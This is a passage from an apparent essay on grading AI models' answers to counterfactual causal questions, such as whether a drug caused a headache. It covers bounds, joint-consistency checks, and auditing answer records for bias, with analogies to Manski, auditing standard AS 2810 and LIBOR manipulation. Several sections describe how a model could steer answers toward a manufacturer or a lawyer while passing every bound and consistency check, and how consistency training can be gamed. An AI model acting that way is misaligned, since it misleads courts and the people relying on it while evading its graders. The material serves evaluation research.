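| None | 0.33 to 1 |
| The drug protects at most 20% of patients | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| The drug protects at most 10% of patients | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| The drug protects nobody | 0.33 |
| Each patient's two outcomes are independent | 0.60 |

The list shows the court that the case depends on whether the drug protects more than 10% of patients, because PN exceeds one half only if it does. A pharmacologist might be able to help with that question, whereas a single answer of 0.4 or 0.8 gives her nothing specific to examine. The grader can check every row by arithmetic, but the trial can't show which assumption is true.

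The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting the whole range. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011), he describes how he and Daniel Nagin studied whether confining young offenders in Utah in residential facilities leads to more reoffending than treating them elsewhere. Without making assumptions about how judges choose sentences, they could draw only weak conclusions from the data. If judges choose whatever sentence makes reoffending least likely, the data suggest that confining everyone would increase it. If judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the data suggest that confining everyone would reduce it. An analyst could have used the same records to support either policy by reporting only one of these results.

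A model can also slant a list by including only assumptions that favour one side. The grader should therefore always require the first row, which adds no assumptions, and can ask for assumptions that favour each side. Choosing the rest of the list is still a matter of judgement.

### Manski's argument and the client who wants a number

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact conclusions that rest on assumptions too strong to believe. His "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In March 2010, the Congressional Budget Office predicted that the American health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office's former director, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, predicted an increase of $562 billion. The two forecasts differed by $700 billion, and neither came with any expression of uncertainty. Holtz-Eakin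 objected to the office's assumptions, not its arithmetic. Manski also describes analysts who start from the conclusion they want and look for assumptions that imply it, which he calls advocacy and which is the same practice as steering an answer by choice of assumption.

The usual objection is that people who make decisions want one number. Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. "Ranges are for cattle," Johnson replied. "Give me a number." The econometrician Jerry Hausman made the same point to Manski at a conference in 1988: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

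Manski answers that most people can give sensible probabilities in surveys of their expectations, and he sees no reason to think policymakers are less capable. He also points to the Bank of England, which has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts of probabilities since 1996. In *The lure of incredible certitude* (Manski, 2019), he reviews the reasons for reporting false precision and concludes that they have appeal in limited contexts at most.

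This evidence only partly supports him. Someone who can state a probability for an event may still misread an identified set. A juror who hears "between 1/3 and 1" may take the middle as the most likely value, although the trial data give no reason to prefer it. The British examples show that institutions can routinely publish uncertainty, but not that readers understand it or make better decisions because of it.

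British government departments also have to give lower and upper bounds and a central estimate for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. That format would satisfy Hausman's client, and a model could use it for the headache patient. The grader could then check both bounds exactly, but the central estimate would still be a single number between them, with the same room for error and steering.

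## Checking many answers against one another

A single answer about the headache trial can fall anywhere in its range. A model's answers are more constrained when it gives several about the same trial, because they all describe the same patients.

Suppose the drug's manufacturer offers an AI assistant that answers questions about the trial. One user asks what share of patients got a headache because of the drug, and the assistant answers 20%. Another asks what share avoided a headache because of the drug, and it answers 40%. The first share can be anything from 20% to 60% and the second anything from 0% to 40%, so bound-based grading gives both answers full credit. Together, the answers imply that the drug prevents twice as many headaches as it causes, but headaches in the trial were more common with the drug than without it.

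The trial fixes the difference between the two shares:

protected = harmed − 0.2

If the drug harmed 20% of patients, it protected nobody, and if it protected 40%, it harmed 60%. The answers "20% harmed" and "40% protected" therefore lack joint consistency. A model's answers are jointly consistent if a single account of the cases could make them all true. On a graph with the harmed share on one axis and the protected share on the other, bound-based grading accepts every point in a square, but only the points on one of its diagonals are consistent with the trial.

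PN and PS constrain each other too. PN is the harmed share divided by the share of treated patients who had a headache, and PS is the harmed share divided by the share of untreated patients who had none. Both divisors are 0.6, so PN and PS must be equal. If a model gives 0.4 for PN and 0.9 for PS, the two answers are inconsistent, even though both lie between 1/3 and 1.

This equality depends on random assignment. Tian and Pearl distinguish two conditions that random assignment satisfies. The weaker one is that each group's headache rate equals the rate everyone would have had under the same treatment. The stronger one is that people who take the drug and people who don't have the same mix of response types. Both give the same bounds, but only the stronger one relates PN to PS. Researchers can test the weaker condition by comparing a trial with outside records, but they cannot test the stronger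 one, so a grader should not assume it holds outside a trial.

A more general identity holds without either condition. Write x for taking the drug and y for having the outcome, with a prime for the opposite:

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS

It holds because everyone who would have the outcome only with the drug either took the drug and had the outcome, or did not take it and did not have the outcome. In the lawsuit over Mr A's death, people who took the drug and had the outcome make up 0.001 of the population, and people with neither the drug nor the outcome make up 0.486. PN is exactly 1, so PNS = 0.001 + 0.486 · PS. A model could answer 0.002 for PNS and 0.03 for PS and receive full credit for both, even though a PS of 0.03 implies a PNS of about 0.016, eight times the model's figure.

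### Testing all the answers at once

A grader can use the linear programme that produced the bounds to test any set of answers that are sums of response types, or fractions of a known group, without a separate identity for every combination of questions. Each answer adds one equation. If a is the share of people who took the drug and had the outcome, an answer of 0.4 for PN becomes h₁ = 0.4a, and an answer of 10% for the protected share becomes p₁ + p₀ = 0.1. The grader adds these equations to the six from the data and uses a solver to check whether any mix without negative shares satisfies them all.

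If a mix remains, it describes the cases in a way that makes every answer true. If none remains, the solver can return multipliers that combine the equations into a contradiction. For the manufacturer's assistant, the contradiction is that the trial requires harmed − protected to be 0.2, while the two answers give −0.2.

The grader has to test all the answers together, because checking them in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose half of a population chooses to take the drug, and the headache rates are 60% and 40% both in the trial and outside it. Without the stronger condition, PN and PS can differ, and PNS is 0.3 · PN + 0.3 · PS. A model answers 0.5 for PN, 0.5 for PS and 0.4 for PNS. Any two of these answers could be true together; for example, a PN of 0.5 and a PNS of 0.4 only require a PS of 0.83. But the three cannot all be true, because the first two imply a PNS of 0.3.

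### The size of a contradiction

A yes-or-no test treats a slip in the third decimal place the same as a reversal of the trial's result. The grader can instead measure the smallest total change that would make the answers jointly possible. This is another linear programme, in which the solver adjusts each answer and minimises the sum of the adjustments.

For the manufacturer's assistant, the smallest total change is 40 percentage points. This could mean lowering the protected share from 40% to 0%, raising the harmed share from 20% to 60%, or lowering the first and raising the second by 20 points each. The grader therefore knows the size of the contradiction and that at least one answer is false, but not which answers are false.

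Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure contradictions in a model's forecasts by the largest profit that someone betting against them could guarantee. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could bet against both forecasts and profit whoever won. The measure is about 0.01 when a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, and they count 0.01 or more as a failure.

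This measure treats contradictions near 0 and 1 as more serious. The total of an 89% forecast for an event and a 1% forecast for its opposite also misses 100% by ten points, but the formula gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.057, almost six times as much. This makes sense for rare outcomes such as Mr B's risk of death, where a small difference in percentage points can be a fifteenfold difference in risk. But for whether the drug caused a particular headache, the smallest change to the answers is easier to interpret, because the grader can express it in numbers of patients, while nobody could settle a bet on the cause.

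Rounding can also create false alarms. If a model rounds the lowest possible PN to 0.33, its answer implies that the drug harmed 19.8% of patients and protected −0.2%, which is impossible. To allow for rounding, the grader can replace each equation with a small interval, such as 0.325 to 0.335, and the programme remains linear.

To account for sampling error, the grader can let the two headache rates vary within their margins, as long as the same pair of rates applies to every answer. The difference between the rates has a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the harmed share could exceed the protected share by 16 to 24 points. If the grader instead widened the range for each answer separately, a model could use a different pair of rates for each question.

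### How the cost grows

For two yes-or-no variables, the test takes a computer almost no time. A thousand answers about the same drug and headaches would add a thousand equations, but the programme would still have eight unknowns. Adding variables requires far more computation. If each variable may depend on all the earlier ones, a response type must specify how each variable reacts to every combination of earlier values. There are 128 such types for three yes-or-no variables, 32,768 for four and about 2.1 billion for five.

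No known method avoids this growth in every case. The underlying problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any probability distribution fits a given list of statements. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) credits Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo with showing in 1990 that the problem is NP-complete when the statements compare sums of ordinary probabilities. An NP-complete problem has a short proof whenever the answer is yes, but nobody knows how to solve every case quickly. Here, the short proof is a population with only a few response types.

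Counterfactual statements are no harder at this level. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard proved in 2022 that deciding whether statements comparing sums of counterfactual probabilities are consistent is also NP-complete. Deciding consistency is harder if the statements multiply unknown probabilities, as a claim that two hidden factors are independent does. It is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Dörfler and colleagues show that using a compact notation for sums over many variables also makes the problem harder. With that notation, counterfactual statements are harder than statements about experiments, on the usual assumptions about complexity, and some cases provably take more than polynomial time.

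*Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) shows that a linear programme can decide whether counterfactual statements are consistent when both the number of variables and the number of values each can take are small. The time needed then grows only moderately with the number of statements. The method uses a single hidden variable, equivalent to a response type, whose value determines how every observed variable responds to the others. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, limiting only one of the two numbers is not enough. A grader can therefore check a long interview about one drug, but would have trouble checking a model's answers about an economy, which has many more variables.

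### Checks on chess engines and forecasters

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of check for models whose answers people cannot grade. The researchers look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then test whether a model's answers are related in the same way. One of their test cases was bail decisions, which are hard to grade partly because a counterfactual is missing. If a judge jails a suspect, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed another crime if released. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

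Their most detailed experiment used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. The program rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns and no castling rights cannot change who should win, so the program should give both versions the same rating. Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one game between masters, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but lowered its estimate to 0% after its own recommended move was played.

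Increasing the program's search eightfold cut the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A model can therefore perform extremely well overall and still contradict itself, and a grader who asks only a few random questions may miss the contradictions.

Paleka and colleagues then asked whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They tested forecasters based on eight language models, using ten kinds of check, each with about 500 sets of related questions. The questions had known outcomes, so the researchers could compute each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared distance between its forecasts and what happened. The table gives the correlation between the size of the contradictions and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

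| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
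| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The "And" check is the same rule that bounds PNS between 0.2 and 0.6 in the headache trial.

These correlations do not show that consistency produces accuracy. Paleka and colleagues note that the correlations arise partly because better models do well on both measures. They also left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing. Their second experiment is more informative because it changed consistency directly. They took forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on related questions and replaced them with the nearest consistent set. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks the researchers had corrected for, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster with no knowledge of the events could also pass seven of the ten checks by answering 50% to every question.

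In forecasting, accuracy and consistency can improve together, because a model that knows more about the world can predict more and contradict itself less. That reason doesn't apply inside the bounds from the headache trial, because even a model that reads the trial perfectly can't use it to narrow the bounds on how many patients the drug protects.

### Checks on causal reasoning

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, applied the idea to PNS itself. They used a word problem in which guests at a party are happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. Xinyu's happiness can therefore affect Celine's, which can affect Daphne's, and then Yasmin's. In this problem happiness never makes anyone unhappy, so monotonicity holds, and PNS for the whole chain is the product of PNS for its links:

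PNS(Xinyu → Yasmin) = PNS(Xinyu → Celine) × PNS(Celine → Daphne) × PNS(Daphne → Yasmin)

The researchers asked seven language models many yes-or-no questions instead of asking for these numbers. For example, they asked whether Celine is happy, and whether she would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. From the answers they calculated 1,000 estimates of each PNS. A model met the standard for a quantity if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the right value. The researchers measured consistency by the same standard, using the model's own estimates in place of the right value.

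Only OpenAI's o1 was both accurate and consistent. The researchers gave GPT-4o worked examples in its instructions and multiplied its estimates for the links. On average, more than 95% of these products were close to the right value, but none of its direct estimates for the whole chain were. The consistency check therefore revealed a weakness that checking only the products would have missed. The remaining models were neither accurate nor consistent. All seven models are now old, and the experiment used a single problem, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

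Maasch and colleagues also describe a type of model that is consistent but wrong, though none of the seven was like this. Such a model might double the true PNS for the whole chain and get the same doubled figure from the chain's links. Comparing its answers with the true values would reveal the error in their experiment, but nothing would reveal it in the headache trial as long as the answers stayed inside the bounds.

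Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, point out that a model can also get an average such as PN exactly right while misjudging many individual cases, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. They therefore count the cases in which a model misjudges whether the cause was necessary. They call the result an inconsistency rate, but they calculate it by comparing the model's answers with the truth, which they know because they built the problems. A grader with only the headache trial's records could not calculate it.

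*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency, which can be run without knowing the true answers. A model answers a question, then changes something in the question and answers the new version, and finally reverses the change and answers again. The first and third answers should match. The researchers tested the check with six fairly small models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and short computer programs.

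On school mathematics, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. On computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. The researchers also used the check as a filter, having a model retry until its first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This improved accuracy on most of the altered versions of the mathematics problems but made little or no difference on the original mathematics problems. On altered programs, it helped the Llama models and hurt the others.

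The check tests whether a model can follow a change and undo it. One small model failed because it repeated the change instead of reversing it. A model might answer 0.4 for PN in the headache trial, then work out what PN would be if the untreated headache rate were 30%. If it then restored the rate to 40% and answered 0.4 again, it would pass, even if the true value were 0.9.

### One convenient population passes every check

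A model can favour the manufacturer in court without ever contradicting itself by choosing one population that fits the trial and answering every question as if that population were real. Using population A from the earlier proof, it would answer that the drug harmed 24% of patients and protected 4%, and that PN and PS are both 0.4. A model that favoured the patient could use population B instead and answer that the drug harmed 54% and protected 34%, and that PN and PS are both 0.9.

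No consistency check can catch this model. Population A satisfies the trial's equations, because the model chose it from the populations that fit the trial. It also satisfies every equation that the model's answers add, because the model took those answers from it. The linear programme therefore always has a solution, however many questions the grader asks. Any other valid check also fails to catch the model, since a valid check has to accept answers that would all be true in a possible population. The trial's records don't help either, because they are equally probable under A and B.

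None of this requires planning. A model that always assumes monotonicity bases every answer on the population in which the drug harms 20% of patients and protects nobody. Its answers therefore all agree, even if it gives them in separate conversations and keeps no record of earlier ones.

Joint consistency still removes a good deal of freedom. Under bound-based grading, a model could place the harmed share, the protected share, PN and PS anywhere in their separate ranges, which gives it four free numbers. With joint consistency, only one remains, the harmed share, which can be anything from 20% to 60%. Once the model has chosen it, the other three follow, and all four answers have the same relative position:

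(harmed − 0.2) / 0.4

The manufacturer's assistant can then no longer report both the least harm and the greatest benefit. Every extra patient it counts as protected adds one to the patients it counts as harmed, so the best consistent answers depend on what matters more to the manufacturer. If avoiding liability matters more, they are 20% harmed and 0% protected. If advertising the drug's benefits matters more, they are 60% harmed and 40% protected. Because the trade-off is one for one, the best choice is at one end of the range unless the two goals matter equally.

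Larger problems leave more numbers undetermined. With two data sources and people who choose their own treatment, there are eight unknowns and six equations, which generally leaves two free numbers. With three treatments and three outcomes, there are 81 unknowns and 15 independent equations, which leaves 66. Many of these numbers may have narrow ranges, but consistency alone does not determine the value of any of them.

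Consistency checks also don't restrict answers across separate cases. If 400 claims concern 400 different drugs, each trial has its own free number, and nothing in one trial limits the choice in another. A model could pass every consistency check and still place all 400 values of PN too low by a tenth of the range. That shift would again move £16 million, as in the earlier example.

### What training for consistency teaches

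A developer might respond by rewarding a model for joint consistency as well as for staying inside the bounds. There is a mathematical argument that this should improve accuracy. The true answers are jointly consistent, and the set of all jointly consistent answers is convex, meaning it has no dents or gaps. Replacing contradictory answers with the nearest consistent ones therefore always reduces the total squared distance from the truth.

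Suppose that population B is the real one, so the drug harms 54% of patients and protects 34%. A model answers that it harms 54% and protects 4%. The first answer is right and the second is wrong, but the grader can see only that they conflict. The model could resolve the conflict in more than one way.

| Answers | Harmed | Protected | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 4% | 0.090 |
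| Nearest consistent pair | 39% | 19% | 0.045 |
| Changing only the harmed share | 24% | 4% | 0.180 |
| Changing only the protected share | 54% | 34% | 0 |

The nearest consistent pair halves the squared error, although it replaces one right answer and one wrong answer with two wrong ones. But a reward for consistency gives the same score to all three corrections, including the one that doubles the error. The score is the same everywhere along the diagonal, just as bound-based grading gives the same score everywhere inside a single range. A small amount of approval from the manufacturer's lawyer would again be enough to determine which pair is chosen, and it would favour 24% and 4%, or an even lower pair.

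Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about such training. When they rewarded small models for matching first and third answers, accuracy on altered school mathematics problems rose slightly more than with the filter alone. They warn that because the model writes all three answers in one response, it may learn to repeat its first answer at the end without doing the reasoning. They had to stop training early to prevent this. They suggest that a developer could generate each step separately, so that the model cannot see its first answer when it writes the third, but this takes more computation. Paleka and colleagues expect a similar problem with forecasts, because a model under training could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better.

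Hüyük and colleagues propose training a model on conversations that pair a question about what happened with one about what would have happened, and rewarding it for getting the relationship between the two right. This can teach accuracy because the researchers know both outcomes in every training problem. A developer who used the method for the headache trial would have to assume the missing outcomes, and the model would learn those assumptions.

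Training for consistency can therefore teach accuracy where the question determines the answer. In a mathematics problem, a contradiction usually comes from a reasoning error, and better reasoning removes both. Such training can also correct a model that misreads the headache trial or fails to account for the harmed outnumbering the protected by 20% of patients. After these corrections, the harmed share can still take any value within its bounds, and a reward for consistency cannot move the model's answer closer to the truth. If the model already leans towards one side, the training only makes the steering harder to detect, because it removes the contradictions that would have exposed it.

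How the grader collects the answers also affects what the check can catch. If the grader asks all its questions in one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and match them. If the grader compares answers from separate conversations with the patient's lawyer and the manufacturer's lawyer, a model that tells each side what it wants to hear will give two values for one PN and fail. A model that gives both lawyers 0.4 will pass even if it consistently favors one side. Detecting that bias takes other tests, such as changing who benefits from the answer or asking questions whose answers the grader already knows.

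## Looking for one-sided answers in the record

A grader who has kept a model's past answers can search them for a lean towards one party without asking any new questions.

The ranges of acceptable answers differ in width and location, so the audit compares answers by relative position, which runs from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the upper. In the headache trial, an answer of 0.4 for PN has a relative position of 0.1. In the lawsuit over Mr A's death, an answer of 0.008 for Mr B's risk is fifty times smaller but has a higher relative position, about 0.2. Questions with a single acceptable answer have no relative position and are excluded. The grader should also exclude any range that is hardly wider than the sampling error in its bounds, because an answer's position there is mostly noise.

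Next, someone marks which end of each range is convenient, and for whom. A manufacturer gains from a low PN if it is accused of causing an injury, but from a high PN if the question is whether its drug caused a recovery. This person should see the questions but not the answers, because almost any set of answers suits somebody, and they could pick that party after reading them.

Suppose that 40 answers in the record affect one manufacturer, and 29 of them lie on the side of the midpoint that is convenient for it. If each answer were equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the others, the count would behave like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin. Writing C(40, k) for the number of ways to choose k answers out of 40, the chance of 29 or more is:

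[C(40, 29) + C(40, 30) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.003

Statisticians call this the sign test. It uses only which side of the midpoint each answer falls on. A few extreme answers therefore cannot dominate the result, but an answer just past the midpoint counts as much as one at the end of the range.

A probability of 0.003 is evidence against even odds, but it is not evidence of steering, because the trials give no reason to expect even odds from an honest model.

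### Where honest answers would fall

One of the two analysts who disagreed about the headache trial doubted that the drug protects many people. Her prior gives a 94% chance that the true PN lies below the midpoint. If all 40 questions were about injuries, she would put nearly every answer on the manufacturer's side without meaning to help anyone. Even with far fewer injury questions, 29 out of 40 would be unremarkable.

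| Share of honest answers on the convenient side | Chance of 29 or more out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 91% |

The test can also miss steering. If 8 of the 40 honest answers would have favoured the manufacturer, a model could move 12 more across the midpoint, leaving 20 on each side.

A mixed set of questions helps to distinguish a constant bias from one that favours an interested party. Suppose that 20 of the 40 questions are about injuries, where the manufacturer wants low values, and 20 are about recoveries, where it wants high ones. The 29 convenient answers consist of 18 low answers about injuries and 11 high answers about recoveries. The model therefore answered below the midpoint on 18 of the 20 injury questions but only 9 of the 20 recovery questions. If it had the same bias towards low answers in both groups, a difference this large in the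 manufacturer's favour would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

This comparison no longer depends on the midpoint, but it assumes that honest positions are alike in the two groups. They may not be, since drugs that reach the market might cause few of the injuries blamed on them and many of the recoveries credited to them. A well-informed model would then show the same pattern. In a record of past questions, who benefits is correlated with what the question is about, and separating the two requires an experiment that assigns the beneficiary at random.

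### A rule from company accounts

Accountants have long dealt with figures that look suspicious together even though each one is defensible. For example, a company has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay, and the evidence may support a range of figures. Auditors of companies listed in the United States assess such estimates first one at a time and then together, under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2810* (2010).

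Paragraph .13 works much like bound-based grading. If a company's figure lies outside the range of reasonable estimates, the auditor treats the difference between it and the nearest reasonable estimate as a misstatement. A figure inside the range is ordinarily not a misstatement, even if the evidence supports a different figure better.

Paragraph .27 covers the estimates as a group. Suppose a company's unpaid bills could reasonably cost it between $4 million and $6 million, with $5 million best supported, and it records $4.2 million. Its warranty repairs could cost between $2 million and $3 million, with $2.5 million best supported, and it records $2.1 million. Neither figure is a misstatement, but both raise reported earnings, by $1.2 million in total. The auditor must evaluate whether the shared direction indicates management bias. An auditor who finds bias must consider whether its effect,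 together with any uncorrected misstatements, makes the accounts materially wrong.

The same paragraph covers estimates that cluster at one end of their ranges one year and at the other end the next. A company might arrange this to offset unusually high or low earnings. A grader can use the same idea, since it requires only the ends of the ranges and some knowledge of what the company wanted each year. A model whose answers move from one end to the other when the manufacturer's interest changes deserves the same scrutiny.

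The rule about shared direction is harder to apply here, because it compares each estimate with the one best supported by the evidence. An accountant can work out that figure from how many customers failed to pay in earlier years, and will eventually learn how many failed to pay this year. A companion standard requires auditors to review earlier estimates in hindsight. In the headache trial, the evidence supports a PN of 1/3 as well as it supports a PN of 1, and no later outcome will show which is right.

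### The banks' hypothetical question

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) shows how hard it is to audit such answers, even with years of daily data. This set of interest rates determined payments on more than $300 trillion of financial contracts, and it came from banks' answers to a hypothetical question. Hou and Skeie (2014) describe the procedure in *LIBOR*. Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow from other banks if it asked for offers and accepted them just before 11 a.m., whether or not it had borrowed anything. The dollar panel had 16 banks for most of the period in question. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the other eight.

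The question often had no single correct answer, as Leggatt (2025) explains in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, a UK Supreme Court judgment on the appeals of two convicted traders. On a typical day the bank had received no offer, so an honest employee might conclude only that the rate would have been between 2.50% and 2.53%, but still had to submit one figure.

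Banks had two motives for submitting a convenient figure. During the financial crisis, a low quote made a bank look sound. Banks also held contracts whose payments depended on LIBOR, so their traders could profit from tiny movements. Leggatt cites an exchange at Deutsche Bank in 2005, when its traders were due to receive payments based on about $15 billion. The employee responsible for the quote had been considering 4.29% but submitted 4.295% at a trader's request. That raised the published rate from 4.29% to 4.29063%, which adds roughly $7,800 to one month's interest on $15 billion. Nobody could have detected this from the quote alone, because the contracts a bank held that day determined whether it gained from a higher or a lower rate.

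### Bunching at the fourth-lowest quote

Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, presents a test for this second kind of manipulation, which he developed with the economist Connan Snider. It needs only the published quotes. The underlying model describes a bank whose true borrowing cost is c and whose quote is q. The bank gains v for each point that LIBOR rises (v is negative if it wants a lower rate), and it bears a cost for misreporting, scaled by δ, that grows with the distance from the truth:

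expected payoff = v × LIBOR − (δ/2)(q − c)²

The quote that maximises this payoff satisfies

q = c + (v/8δ) × G(q)

where G(q) is the probability that the quote will be among the middle eight. The 8 is there because each of those quotes has one eighth of the weight in the average.

Suppose a bank's true cost is 5.30% and v/8δ is −0.05, so it would like to quote 5.25%. The fourth-lowest quote among the other fifteen banks is 5.28%. Below 5.28%, the bank's quote drops out of the average, so going lower has no further effect on LIBOR but still increases the risk of detection. The bank therefore stops at 5.28%. Banks that want a lower rate should bunch at the fourth-lowest quote, provided they can predict roughly where it will be. A bank that only wanted to look financially sound would have no particular reason to quote that rate.

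Honest banks may bunch there too if their true costs are close together. Youle accepts that any distribution of quotes can be explained as truthful unless the researcher restricts what the true costs could have been. He restricts them with a statistical model in which each bank's cost depends on the recent costs of all the banks. The model allows the costs of two American banks to move together in the long run, but it doesn't allow a bank's cost to keep following whichever bank is fourth-lowest that day. If Citigroup and JP Morgan usually have similar costs and sit side by side near the fourth-lowest quote, the model predicts that they will bunch, but not that Citigroup will stay at the fourth-lowest quote after JP Morgan moves away and another bank takes its place.

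This model's predicted quotes serve as the honest benchmark. Because manipulating banks stop at the fourth-lowest quote, fewer quotes should fall just below it than the benchmark predicts. The table shows the share of three-month dollar quotes that were below the fourth-lowest quote by no more than one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point).

| Period | Actual quotes | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
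| January 2005 to July 2007 | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| August 2007 to August 2008 | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| February to September 2009 | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| All periods | 7.1% | 10.5% |

The shortage is statistically significant in every period except the last. Many quotes that the benchmark placed just below the fourth-lowest quote were in fact just above it, as the theory of manipulation predicts.

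Youle also ran the test on simulated banks, 12 that sometimes manipulated their quotes and four that never did. The results show how often the test flagged one bank of each kind at the 5% level.

| Largest shift a manipulating bank might want | Days of data | Manipulating bank flagged | Honest bank flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 basis points | 150 | 40% | 16% |
| 12.5 basis points | 500 | 60% | 11% |
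| 2.5 basis points | 150 | 29% | 20% |
| 2.5 basis points | 500 | 42% | 23% |

A test at the 5% level should flag an honest bank 5% of the time. Across all the simulations, this one did so 10% to 29% of the time, because manipulating banks' quotes cluster around that of any honest bank with the fourth-lowest quote. It flagged the manipulating bank in 29% to 60% of the simulations. The text beside Youle's table gives detection rates of up to 100%, which do not match the table. These error rates make the test weak evidence against any one bank, and Youle acknowledges that it cannot single out individual quotes. The pooled results are more convincing, though they still depend on the model of true costs.

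Youle's point about truthful quotes also applies to counterfactual answers. All 40 answers about the manufacturer could fall at the end of the range that the manufacturer prefers, and all could still be right. To treat this pattern as evidence of steering, the grader has to assume where honest answers would fall, because the data don't show it.

That assumption is hard to obtain from the answers themselves. Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*, lists an untainted benchmark among the requirements for any statistical test for cheating. Youle had to fit his benchmark to the quotes he suspected, so manipulation would make the benchmark bunch too, partly hiding the effect. A grader who took a model's average past position as its honest position would have a worse problem, because the average would include any lean present in every answer,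 and the grader would not detect it. Another model's answers would be a better benchmark only if that model had not learned the same habits from similar training text.

### What the traders' messages added

Unlike Youle, investigators had a record of what the traders wanted each day. Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), fined Barclays £59.5 million. The FSA compared 111 requests from the bank's traders with the dollar quotes Barclays then submitted, according to its *Final Notice* (2012). About 70% of the quotes were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent, and 16% were unclear. For EURIBOR, the equivalent euro rate, the quotes were consistent with 86% of 42 requests.

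Leaving out the unclear cases, about 78 dollar quotes matched the traders' requests and 16 did not. If a match and a mismatch were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than one in a billion by the sign test. Even odds are again only an assumption, since a trader may have asked for a move that the market was already making, and some requests were easy to satisfy, such as one for a rate that was unchanged or lower. But one day in February 2007 is hard to explain this way. A trader asked for a low one-month EURIBOR quote, a high three-month quote and a low six-month quote. Barclays lowered the first by one basis point, raised the second by two and lowered the third by one. A constant bias cannot produce movements in both directions on the same day.

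The messages also showed what the employees would otherwise have submitted. "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting," one employee wrote to a trader, referring to the last two digits of the rate. Another told the FSA that he had moved quotes by one or two basis points to help traders but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he submitted. His changes stayed inside the range, so checking whether the bank could have borrowed at those rates would not have exposed them.

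Economists disagree about how much the statistics contributed. Abrantes-Metz, who took part in the early work, calls LIBOR the perfect example of effective statistical screening, because published analyses raised suspicions in the spring and summer of 2008 and investigations began that October. Hou and Skeie consider the statistical evidence limited and credit the internal messages with showing intent. The two accounts are compatible if the statistics prompted the investigations and the messages supplied the proof. The early analyses mainly concerned quotes that seemed too low for the banks' risk during the crisis, so they pointed towards the right banks without establishing that traders had influenced the rate.

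Later research came closer to the audit described here by taking each bank's own interests into account. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* tests whether banks shifted their quotes in the direction that would benefit their LIBOR-related positions. Using quotes from 2001 to 2012, it finds evidence consistent with manipulation. The evidence is stronger for the banks that regulators eventually punished, and it disappears for all banks after the investigations that began in 2010. Both findings support the method because they connect its results to events outside the quotes.

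The courts then had to decide whether a convenient figure inside the range is false. In 2022, an American appeals court reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank employees, holding that a quote is not false, whatever the motive behind it, if the bank could have borrowed at that rate. The court's test is essentially bound-based grading. Leggatt points out that, taken literally, no inflated quote could ever fail it, because a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate.

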